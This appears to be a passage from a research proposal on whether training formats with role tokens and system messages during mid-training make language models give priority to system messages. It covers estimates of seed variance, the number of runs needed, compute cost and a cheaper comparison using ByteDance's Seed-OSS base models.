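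Using more prompts measures one model's score more precisely, but it doesn't show whether the format caused the difference between two models, because models trained in the same way with different random seeds also get different scores. If the standard deviation of the true score between such runs is 3 points, two runs with the same format will differ by at least 5 points about a quarter of the time, even with unlimited prompts.

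The number of runs needed for each format is roughly

R = 7.84 × 2 × (σ² + s²) / d²

where d is the difference to detect and s is the error from using a limited number of prompts, all in percentage points. With 1,560 prompts, s is about 1.3. For σ = 3 and d = 5, the formula gives 6.7 runs, or about eight after a correction for small samples. If σ is only 1 point, three runs are enough.

Nobody seems to have measured σ, the variation between seeds, for system-message priority. Ettinger and colleagues' two mid-training runs with different seeds differed by up to 1.4 points on groups of ordinary benchmarks. Priority could easily vary more, since most training data hardly constrains it. A sensible first step would be to train four models with the same format but different seeds and measure how much their system-message priority differs.

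Repeated runs need deliberately different seeds. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes fully deterministic training, which helps trace a sudden jump in the loss to a bad batch of data. Repeating a deterministic run with the same seed and data would produce the same model.

The experiment would take a moderate amount of computation. Four formats with eight runs each, at 10 billion tokens per run, total 320 billion tokens. Very small models may not be suitable, because Baines and colleagues found that mid-training had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose they tried. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so with a 12-billion-parameter model, all the mid-training runs together would take less than half the computation of one of Akter and colleagues' four pretraining runs. Post-training would require additional computation.

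The experiment would cover only mid-training. Even if the formats made no difference there, including role tokens from the first step of pretraining might still help, but testing that would cost far more.

### A cheaper test with Seed-OSS

Researchers could test this without new pretraining by using ByteDance's two Seed-OSS base models, one trained with synthetic instruction data and one without. They could give both models the same SFT, first on data without conflicts and then on data with them, and score them with the roles swapped. The test would be at a much more realistic scale than most of the experiments above.

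A large difference would show that the two checkpoints respond differently to the same post-training, but not why. The format of the instruction data is undisclosed, so the cause could be role tokens, system messages, a few conflict examples or more practice at answering questions. The model with instruction data is also better at mathematics, and a more capable model might learn anything faster in SFT, including the ranking.

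Repeating the SFT with different seeds would show how much of the difference comes from post-training. It couldn't separate the effect of the instruction data from chance differences between the two pretraining runs, because ByteDance released only one model of each kind.

If the two models scored the same, that would be evidence against the idea that instruction data in general makes system messages more authoritative. Early conflict examples could still help, because the instruction data may not have contained any.
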